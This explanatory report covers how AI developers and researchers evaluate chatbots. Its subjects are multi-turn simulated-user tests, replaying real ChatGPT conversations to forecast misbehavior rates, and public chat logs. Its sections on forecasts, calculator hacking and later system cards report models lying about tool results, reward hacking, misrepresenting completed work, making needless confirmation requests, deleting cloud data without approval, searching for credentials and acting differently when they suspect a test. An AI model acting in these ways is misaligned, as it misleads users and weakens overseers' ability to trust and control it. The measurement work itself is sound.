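Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, report that harm rises steadily with conversation length. They had a model write 100 openings for each combination of three kinds of harm (sexual content, misinformation and violence) and three products (a general chatbot, a medical assistant and a financial one). Mistral 7B, a small open model, played the user in 6,300 conversations with seven target models. Each conversation had a limit of five, six or seven turns, and GPT-4o judged the results.

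A conversation counted as harmful if it contained at least one harmful reply, so a longer one had more chances to include one. The last column below shows the results expected if every turn carried the same risk, which is about 1.2% based on the five-turn result.

| Maximum turns | Harmful conversations | Expected with constant risk per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
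| 7 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

The extra turns alone could therefore explain almost all of the increase. Users face more total risk in a longer conversation, but the figures don't show that the models' safeguards weakened as it went on. The simulated user also knew how many turns remained and became more direct toward the end, so the later replies answered harder messages.

A tester could isolate the effect of length by making the same request after two harmless turns and after twenty, then comparing only the replies to that request. The earlier study of long adversarial conversations comes closer to isolating length than SAGE does, because the models it tested gave less safe replies even as the user's messages became milder.

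Some failures become rarer as a conversation gets longer. Gupta and colleagues tested whether models favor their own work when they are supposed to judge neutrally. This bias tended to decrease when the conversation continued past the first turn, which gave the model a chance to take back its initial answer.

The stopping rule can also create the false impression that longer conversations make the behavior less likely. Bloom ends a conversation as soon as it has drawn out the behavior, or at the turn limit, so the longest conversations are mostly those in which the model resisted. A fair comparison has to vary the turn limit, as Gupta and colleagues did, rather than simply compare long conversations with short ones.

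### Changing one thing at a time

*SAGE* also varied the user's personality, giving each simulated user a high or low level of five traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. The user with high levels of all five got a harmful reply in 13.3% of conversations, twice the average of 6.7%. But each opening went to only one of the 32 personalities, so each personality had its own set of about 28 openings. Openings about sexual content led to a harmful reply in 14.1% of conversations, against 3.0% for misinformation and 3.9% for violence. A personality that happened to get more of the sexual openings, or more difficult ones, would look more dangerous than it was.

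*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by branching from a shared history. It covers conversations in which teenagers aged 13 to 17 talk to a chatbot about mental health, relationships and related dangers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with an opening message and facts that the teenager could reveal later. A model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, following checkpoints that the clinicians set but wording each message to fit the chatbot's last reply.

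When the chatbot reaches a chosen point, such as refusing a request, the researchers copy the conversation. In one copy the teenager accepts the refusal, and in another they push back. The copies share the same history up to that point, and it is on-policy because the chatbot wrote its own side of it. The scenarios have 983 variants in all, and the researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots.

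When the chatbots had no added system prompt, pushing back raised the failure rate for helping with substance misuse by 11.9 percentage points and for diagnosing mental illness by 11.8. Declining an offer of outside help made chatbots 17.6 points more likely to encourage the teenager to depend on them emotionally. With a system prompt that gave the user's age range and set out safety rules, that increase was only 1.6 points. The same prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases.

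The overall rates are higher than a single teenager's risk, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any branch. A chatbot with an independent 5% risk in each of nine branches would fail in 37% of scenarios. The matched comparisons don't have this problem, but they leave out some of the worst behavior. They include only conversations in which the chatbot had set a limit, because a teenager has nothing to push back against if the chatbot never refuses a request.

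### The writer's assumptions

The person or model that writes the openings determines which kinds of failure are tested for. Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4's had the strongest Democratic slant. A chatbot that stays balanced on neutral questions but follows the lead of a partisan user would pass a test made of GPT-5's questions and might fail one made of Grok 4's.

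The choice of model to play the user also matters. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues instructed a target to become increasingly peppy during a conversation, then checked whether different simulated users could bring this out. The instructed target scored only about one point higher than an ordinary one on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points higher with the other models. A tester who used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the target barely had the trait.

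Changing how much the testing model reasoned also changed the targets' ranking in the test of self-favoring bias, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish the full seed configuration with every result. Researchers could also estimate how much a result depends on the writer by running the test with two or three different ones.

Selecting seeds can build in assumptions too. Anthropic suggests trying draft seeds on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and dropping those unlikely to be informative. This saves money, but seeds chosen partly because older models failed on them may miss the ways new models fail.

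Expert writers can also miss problems outside their experience. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios reflect what the clinicians had seen in practice. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot because they don't want to see a clinician may have different problems, or describe them differently. In all 12 assessments, clinicians rated the teenager simulated by GPT-5.6 Terra as "mostly" or "very" realistic, but no adolescents checked its messages.

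## Replaying real user conversations on a new model

A company with a released chat product can draw on the millions of conversations its users have already had, instead of relying on invented scenarios. Deployment simulation replays a representative sample of those conversations with an unreleased model. Williams and colleagues tested the method only on the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which reason in writing before they answer.

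### The five steps

1. The developer samples user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the released model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that the developer doesn't yet track.
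4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the judge's instructions for each kind, and measures how often each occurs in the new replies. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The last step lets Williams and colleagues test the forecast. They check whether the audit missed an important new misbehavior, whether known kinds became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were.

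Their judge was GPT-5 Thinking, with separate instructions for each of 20 categories. Eleven categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover misaligned behavior, such as inventing a tool's results. For these nine, the judge also reads the model's private reasoning, but in every category it labels only the final reply.

Sampling by message gives long conversations more weight. If 90 conversations have two user messages each and 10 have 40 each, the long ones make up 10% of the conversations but 69% of the messages. OpenAI instead sampled conversations uniformly and replaced the final reply in each, according to its GPT-5.6 system card. Under that rule, the long conversations would make up 10% of the sample. If a failure is more common in long conversations, the two rules give different rates, so a forecast and its later check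 need to use the same one.

### Reading the arrow

Williams and colleagues write X→Y for a simulation in which model X replies to conversations from model Y's deployment. For example, 5.4→5.2 means that GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that users had with GPT-5.2, its predecessor (there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking).

If *r*(X→Y) is the rate of some misbehavior in the simulation and *r*(X) is its rate when X is in use, the forecast is simply

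**r(X) ≈ r(X→Y)**

This requires users to bring similar conversations to both models and X to behave in the replay as it would in the live product. The prefixes in a 5.4→5.2 simulation are off-policy because GPT-5.2 wrote the assistant's earlier turns. A 5.4→5.4 simulation uses on-policy prefixes, but nobody can run it until GPT-5.4 has users.

OpenAI published an earlier version of the research in December 2025. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that work could predict whether a misbehavior would become far more common. The 2026 study slightly refined the misalignment categories and tested the more ambitious claim that a simulation can forecast how often a misbehavior will occur.

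### Whose conversations are in the sample

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments.

| Model | Dates of the last user message | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7 to November 11, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12 to December 9, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 12 to March 26, 2026 | 700,000 |

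All the conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, and conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which their software could not yet process.

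The forecasts therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. People who want to discuss something embarrassing or illegal are presumably more likely to use a temporary chat or refuse permission. Businesses that use the API write their own system prompts, which can change a model's behavior. The forecasts would also underestimate how often a model misreads contracts if users normally attach them as files.

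Checking the forecast after release doesn't reveal such problems, because the later sample excludes the same kinds of conversations. Suppose the excluded conversations made up 30% of traffic and failed three times as often as the rest. The true failure rate would be 1.6 times the rate in the sample (0.7 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6), yet the forecast could match the later measurement exactly.

OpenAI's software also removed account identifiers and identifiable information before the researchers used the conversations. This protects users but may slightly change the test. If the software deletes a home address from a message, the new model can't misuse the address and may reply differently than it would have to the original message.

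Privacy also limits who can run or check a simulation. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that developers usually can't share real conversations with outside researchers. OpenAI publishes only aggregate rates and comparisons, so outsiders can't read the flagged replies to see whether the judge was right. They can run the method on public chat logs instead, although the forecasts are less accurate.

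### How close the forecasts came

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts, one for each of the 20 categories in each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with the rates they later measured. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, on which a change from 1 to 2 counts as much as a change from 100 to 200. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times larger. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strongest test.

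The table shows some of those forecasts. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
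| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best at predicting lying about tools, that is, misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer that saw such a forecast before release would have had time to look for the cause.

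The forecast rate of disallowed content was lower than the real rate in eight of the 11 categories, higher in two and the same in one. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a release decision because they make a model look safer than it is.

Some misbehaviors are always far more common than others, so a method can achieve a high correlation by distinguishing common failures from rare ones. The developer could already do this from the previous model's record. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 either way.

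The "actual" rates also come from the judge. If it wrongly flagged 5 harmless replies in every 100,000, it would probably do so in both the simulation and production, and the two rates would agree partly because they included the same mistakes. The comparison tests only whether the simulated rates match the judge's rates after release.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a misbehavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the developer intended.

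Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 reply to GPT-5 conversations, and calculator hacking showed up in the new replies. The audit would therefore have found the behavior before release. Searching the old conversations for failures would have missed it, because GPT-5 had not behaved this way. A tester who wrote scenarios by hand would have had to think of the behavior first.

This is still only one success, and probably an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behavior in the study and the audit had many examples to find. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

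For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. Their audit of real conversations found none, which is consistent with the prediction. However, this holds only if the audit catches every behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample. A subtle behavior could appear more often than that and still not be flagged as misaligned.

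Calculator hacking also produced the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a closer forecast of 11 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

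### The guess that nothing will change

Assuming that every rate will stay the same takes almost no work, so a simulation should predict better than that to be worth running. Williams and colleagues' main hypothesis for GPT-5.4 was that it would, and the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If *p* is the forecast rate and *k* is the share of real replies that the judge flagged, the score is

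**−[k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p)]**

and lower is better. The score is lowest when *p* equals *k*. Being wrong by a given factor costs about 100 times as much when the real rate is 300 per 100,000 as when it is 3, so common failures dominate the average.

The researchers compared the two methods by taking the difference between the methods' scores in each category and averaging the 20 differences. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favor one as the other. The researchers therefore tried all 1,048,576 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the differences. About 66% of these gave an average at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed average, so the reported *p*-value was 0.66. A value below 0.05 would normally count as evidence that the simulation was better.

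The forecast for fabricated facts, meaning claims that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, was less than half the actual rate. This error hurt the simulation's average more than any other, and without this category the average would have favored the simulation. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that its judge for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision, so this category is also one of the less trustworthy ones. But dropping it after seeing the result would be cherry-picking, particularly since the simulation's success in forecasting lies about tools helped its average almost as much.

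Many rates stayed about the same, so the simple guess that they wouldn't change was hard to beat. The simulation came closer than that guess in three of the nine categories where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and in eight of the 11 where it changed by more. The second result makes the simulation look better than it is, because it includes only categories where the simple guess was wrong by at least a factor of 1.5, and nobody can identify those categories before release.

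The simple guess can never predict a change, which is a more basic weakness. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulations correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time across the three releases. They also did much better than OpenAI's difficult prompts in the categories where both apply. But simulations were sometimes falsely reassuring. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8.

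A developer can use both methods. The previous model's rate is a sensible starting estimate, and a simulated rate far from it is a reason to investigate. OpenAI used the early GPT-5.4 forecasts in roughly this way, to check for worrying increases.

### Preregistration and corrections

Researchers who preregister a study publish their predictions and scoring rules before they see the outcome, so they can't adjust either to fit it. This is especially useful when outsiders can't examine the data. Williams and colleagues filed their predictions for GPT-5.4 with the Open Science Framework, a public repository, on March 6, 2026.

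They describe this as happening before the model's release, but OpenAI dated the system card March 5. The measurement period also implies a March 5 release, since it began on March 12 and was meant to start seven days after release. The difference hardly matters because the conversations used for the check had not yet taken place.

A more important change came after the release, when the team made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. They kept the same categories, measurement period, hypotheses and scoring rules. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so they made the new forecasts without knowing the results, but OpenAI did not have these forecasts when it decided to release the model. The results in the previous sections come from these later forecasts.

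The improvements did not make every forecast more accurate. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000. The April forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 63.4, so the GPT-5.4 estimate was closer if the two used comparable measurements.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in their inputs. One was that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the error made a prediction of no change look far less accurate than it was. With the wrong figure, the *p*-value for the main hypothesis was 0.20, and the average score favored the simulation. With the correct figure, the *p*-value rose to 0.66, and the average score favored the prediction of no change.

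The other mistake was in the forecasts based on difficult prompts. Correcting it made those forecasts stronger and raised the *p*-value for the simulation's advantage over them from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat the advantage as confirmed, even though the *p*-value is still below 0.05, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

Both corrections made the simulation look worse, and the team published the results from before and after, which makes it less likely that they chose the corrections to favor the method. The corrections also show how much a comparison of 20 categories can depend on a single number.

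### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the replay than in the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to its own conversations.

If the replay environment were perfect, 5.4→5.4 would give the same rate as production, apart from chance. Any larger gap is an error in the environment. The gap between 5.4→5.2 and 5.4→5.4 has a different cause, because the same model replies in the same environment and only the source of the conversations changes. That gap measures the effect of using prefixes from the older model. The total error combines the two:

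**r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]**

The total error can be smaller than either of its parts because the two can partly cancel. Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-5.4's real rate for some failure is 30 per 100,000, a replay of its own conversations gives 15, and a replay of GPT-5.2's gives 24. The simulated environment halves the rate and the older prefixes raise it by 60%, so the forecast of 24 is only 20% too low. A developer who saw only the total error would think the simulation was better than it was, and fixing the environment alone would make the forecast worse.

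In the real results, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must have accounted for at least a factor of eight. This is plausible because calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser, so it depends on that tool working in the replay as it does in the product.

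Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Tools that depend on things that change, such as web pages or a user's files, are a harder problem, because the same search may return different results later. For coding agents, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

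OpenAI regards this as good news, because a developer can improve its own software but can't control how users behave. But the conclusion applies to a series of fairly similar models. If a new model were the first that could make phone calls, users would start conversations unlike any in the old traffic, and the error from older prefixes could be much larger than a factor of 2.5. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method can handle such a change.

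### Which weeks to sample

A developer also has to choose how far back to sample conversations. A long period covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal changes, such as students asking for homework help during term. Conversations from a short, recent period are more like the ones the new model will have when it launches.

Williams and colleagues used conversations from long periods, and later concluded that recent ones might have been better. They tracked each category's rate week by week. For a typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, but the largest changes tended to come with a new model. OpenAI also updated system prompts during the deployments, so some of the weekly variation may reflect changes in the product rather than in its users.

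Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rate of some failure rose from 10 per 100,000 in August to 20 in November because people's questions changed. If the rise was steady, a sample spread evenly over the period would give about 15. For a release in late November, the recent rate of 20 would probably be a better guide. But if the November figure came from a single unusual week, perhaps after an election, the longer sample would be safer. One option is to base the main forecast on the most recent weeks and use older ones to see how much the forecast changes.

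A short period also gives fewer conversations. This is unlikely to be a problem for ChatGPT, but a small product might need several months of traffic to see a rare failure even once.

Weekly variation also affects the check after release. The GPT-5.4 results cover two weeks, starting a week after launch. A forecast that was accurate for those weeks could be wrong by the summer even if the model never changed.

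### One reply at a time

The new model writes only one reply in each simulation, so users never react to it. Suppose a new model flatters people more than its predecessor. In real use, a user might respond by sharing increasingly grand beliefs, which the model would then flatter too. In a replay, the less flattering predecessor wrote the first 20 replies, so the new model continues a conversation that it might never have produced.

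In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. The error decomposition also suggests the limitation had a modest effect in this study. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, while GPT-5.2's don't. If those reactions had greatly changed the failure rates, the gap between 5.4→5.4 and 5.4→5.2 would have been large, but it never exceeded a factor of about 2.5.

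That still matters for a category such as emotional reliance, where the real rate was three times the forecast. People usually become dependent on a chatbot gradually, so a single reply probably misses part of the effect, though the replay environment may also have contributed to the gap. Adaptive tests with simulated users, such as those for teenagers, can follow a longer exchange, but the tester has to trust that the simulated user reacts as a real one would.

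The judge can also miss a failure that only becomes clear over several replies. A model might give slightly worse medical advice each time the user pushes back, without any one reply breaking a rule.

### Use in later system cards

By July 2026, OpenAI was using deployment simulation in its system cards to compare models as well as to estimate rates. OpenAI compared a simulation of the new GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so that errors affecting both would tend to cancel out.

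The earlier harassment figures show why this can help. The simulation of GPT-5.2 gave a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, well below the actual 56.0. The simulation of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5, about 3% lower. Applying that change to GPT-5.2's actual rate gives a forecast of 54.4, much closer to GPT-5.4's actual 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. But the same adjustment would have improved only four of the nine disallowed-content forecasts with available figures, while making four worse and leaving one about the same. The adjustment can't correct an error that affects only the new model.

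The GPT-5.6 comparison predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%. Among misaligned behaviors, concealed uncertainty fell by 10% and misrepresenting completed work by about 30%. The simulation showed no calculator hacking, and the audit found no new kind of misalignment.

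OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. With about 20 categories, up to two would pass this test on average even if nothing had changed. OpenAI did not adjust for this, so one or two of the four changes could be false alarms.

The replay environment seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, which was mostly consistent with chance, and a factor of 1.5 for misaligned behavior. A developer can run this check before releasing the next model because it requires only the old model.

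However, the company didn't complete the final step for GPT-5.5, because it had changed its method between the two cards and couldn't fairly compare the old forecasts with the real rates. It said it would prioritize such checks in future cards. Without them, readers can't tell how accurate the forecasts are. Keeping a frozen copy of the old method for one more round would solve the problem, with some extra work.

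OpenAI has also used the method to study coding agents on its own employees' tasks. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both the new model and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol 73, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Despite its lower total, Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. Signs that the models suspected a test were also more common in the simulation than in the original traffic, which makes the result harder to interpret.

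In December 2026, OpenAI described replaying a fixed set of production conversations as a way to make models easier to compare, since the users and tasks in live traffic keep changing. But a fixed set will gradually stop resembling current traffic, so a developer that also wants to forecast rates would need to keep drawing new conversations.

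## Public chat logs as a substitute for private ones

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so they need another source of starting conversations to forecast a model's failure rates. Several groups have published large collections of real users' chats with chatbots, which anyone can download and replay. In June 2026, OpenAI compared forecasts based on one of these collections with failure rates in its own traffic, which outsiders can't see.

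### How researchers collected the logs

OpenAI used WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues built by setting up two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site for AI demonstrations. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice that the researchers could publish their conversations. From April 2023 to the end of April 2024, the chatbots recorded about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the replies in 76% of the conversations.

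Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe a collection of similar size in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Their website offered 25 models, and users could talk to one or compare two side by side. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use. Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, an open model that was the site's default. Zheng and colleagues suggest that other researchers keep the users' messages and generate new answers. This is simple for an opening message, but in a longer conversation Vicuna's earlier replies stay in the prefix.

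Two newer collections extend into 2025.

| Collection | Period | Conversations | Average turns | User messages flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1.0 million | 2.0 | 3.1% |
| WildChat | April 2023 to April 2024 | 1.0 million | 2.5 | 6.1% |
| WildChat-4.8M | 2023 to July 2025 | 3.2 million | 1.6 | not reported |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 | 4.6 | 2.9% |

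The flags come from OpenAI's moderation service, which may have changed between measurements, and the LMSYS figure comes from a sample of only 1,000.

WildChat-4.8M continues the original WildChat with newer models. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) reports that the dataset is named for the 4.8 million conversations collected, but that a toxicity filter reduced the public version to 3.2 million. A test that starts from the public version will therefore miss many failures that follow abuse or sexual requests.

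WildChat also contains a lot of repetition. Suh and Chang began with 1.67 million English conversations and kept 225,000 after removing duplicates, templated prompts and overlap with other collections. The original WildChat has fewer than half a million English conversations, so most of those added later were probably repetitive. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) traced huge spikes in the later data to identically templated prompts for tasks such as translation. A tester who sampled at random would spend much of the budget on these prompts.

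ShareChat (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations that people had on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity and then chose to share through a public link. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues argue that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. Using conversations shared afterwards avoids this problem but introduces selection bias, because people presumably share the useful or funny ones and keep the embarrassing ones to themselves.

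### Who the users were

WildChat's users probably included many people who work in IT, since few others visit Hugging Face. Links to the chatbots also circulated on Reddit, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. LMSYS-Chat-1M's users were mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* therefore treats the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations as evaluation sessions.

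Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat-4.8M with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of use in WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot. The shares were 14.5% and 5.1% for programming, and 0.6% and 3.2% for travel. Even WildChat's occasional users resembled Copilot's most active ones. Some of the gap must come from differences between the products, since people use a search engine's chatbot to look things up. Despite these problems, *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat "likely the best public dataset that exists".

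A few users can also have a large effect on the measured rate of rare failures. One prompt in WildChat, copied from the internet, tells the chatbot to become an uncensored character that writes explicit stories. It appears 3,903 times but came from 211 users. If each copy is in a separate conversation, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 375 of them. A new model that complied with 30% of these would give about 110 disallowed sexual replies to this prompt alone. GPT-5.4 gives about the same number per 100,000 replies in real traffic for all sexual content.

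Suh and Chang's results suggest that reweighting WildChat to match the mix of topics in ordinary use would leave most of its skew in place. They trained a simple classifier to tell, from the user's messages alone, whether a conversation came from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. It was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After they matched the two collections on topic, type of task, kind of follow-up and length, it was still right 74.9% of the time.

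The choice of public log can greatly change a model's score, though a difference that a classifier can detect may not affect how often the model fails. Suh and Chang also trained models to play the user on each of seven collections, then had them bring the same 100 mathematics problems to the same assistant. The assistant's success rate ranged from 9.6% to 26.8%, depending on which collection the simulated user was trained on. The study measured success at mathematics rather than safety.

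### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. A blog post by Sheahan and Carroll about the same work adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5, so its figures differ slightly from those in the paper.

Sheahan and Carroll report that forecasts from public WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Individual forecasts could be much further off; 95% were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate.

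WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing, but a tester using it to compare two similar OpenAI models on one kind of failure would be wrong more than a third of the time.

The replay did reproduce a failure new to GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator at about the same rate in the WildChat replies as in real use. An outsider auditing those replies could have found the failure without access to OpenAI's data.

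OpenAI has published real rates for several models, so outsiders now have a simpler way to estimate rates. Using GPT-5.2's rates to forecast GPT-5.4's gives an average error of about a factor of 2, which is probably at least as accurate as replaying WildChat would have been. Replaying public logs is more useful when a developer has published no rates or when the aim is to find new failures.

An outsider might not match OpenAI's accuracy. Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat replies with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses. An outsider using the API may get different replies, because the API doesn't necessarily include ChatGPT's system prompt or all of its safeguards. Outsiders also need their own judge. The factor of 2.44 is therefore better read as the accuracy possible with public conversations when everything else matches the real product.

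### Failures that involve tools

The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehavior that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. These include lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work and promising to work in the background. WildChat has few conversations in which a model would do any of these things.

Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six tool-related categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average error factor of only 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. An error factor can't be below 1, so errors 37 times larger would have to be at least 37. The two figures presumably come from different calculations, and a few extreme errors may dominate the larger one. The direction of the result is clearer than its size, since a separate measure of forecast error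 was also significantly worse for these categories.

The test probably understates the problem for coding agents. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with tools are much less common than in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Judging without the model's reasoning

OpenAI's judge normally reads the model's private reasoning when it looks for misaligned behavior, but outsiders usually can't see this reasoning. Both teams therefore repeated the grading without it, using only the final replies and, in Sheahan and Carroll's version, the tool calls. For misaligned behavior, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the blog post. The increase in the paper was not statistically significant.

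Errors grew about threefold for concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents a guess as certain, a large loss that the average obscures. For example, a model might reason that it can't remember when a bridge opened, then tell the user it was 1931. The judge can see that the model was guessing only if it has the reasoning. Otherwise, the reply looks the same as one from a model that knew the answer, and checking the date won't reveal the problem if 1931 happens to be right.

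### Ranking models from different developers

Developers can't share private conversations with each other, so public logs are one of the few ways to test competing models on the same realistic starting conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers. They asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behavior in the replies, rather than check for a list of categories, because developers have different rules about what their models may say.

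Sheahan and Carroll then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for synthetic audits. For the 11 models in both rankings, the Spearman correlation was 0.973 (1 would mean identical orders). Both rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The Petri scores came from a published chart that didn't label every model, so they had to infer some of the names from release dates.

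Such close agreement is surprising, because Petri's invented scenarios are meant to draw out rare and serious misbehavior, while in 3% of the WildChat sample the user just says hello. One explanation is that a general tendency toward safe behavior affects how a model responds in both everyday and high-stakes situations. If so, a quick test on ordinary conversations could provide some evidence about dangers too rare to appear in the test itself.

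Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation. Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, which WildChat also detects. The agreement would then be no evidence that WildChat measures serious risks, and it would suggest that Petri's overall score doesn't isolate them well either. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Researchers could compare the WildChat ranking with Petri scores for only the most serious behaviors, such as undermining human oversight. If the correlation stayed high, the more optimistic explanation would be more plausible.

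Release dates may also explain some of the agreement. If newer models generally do better on both tests, the rankings will match even if the tests measure different things. A stricter comparison would use only models released within a few months of each other.

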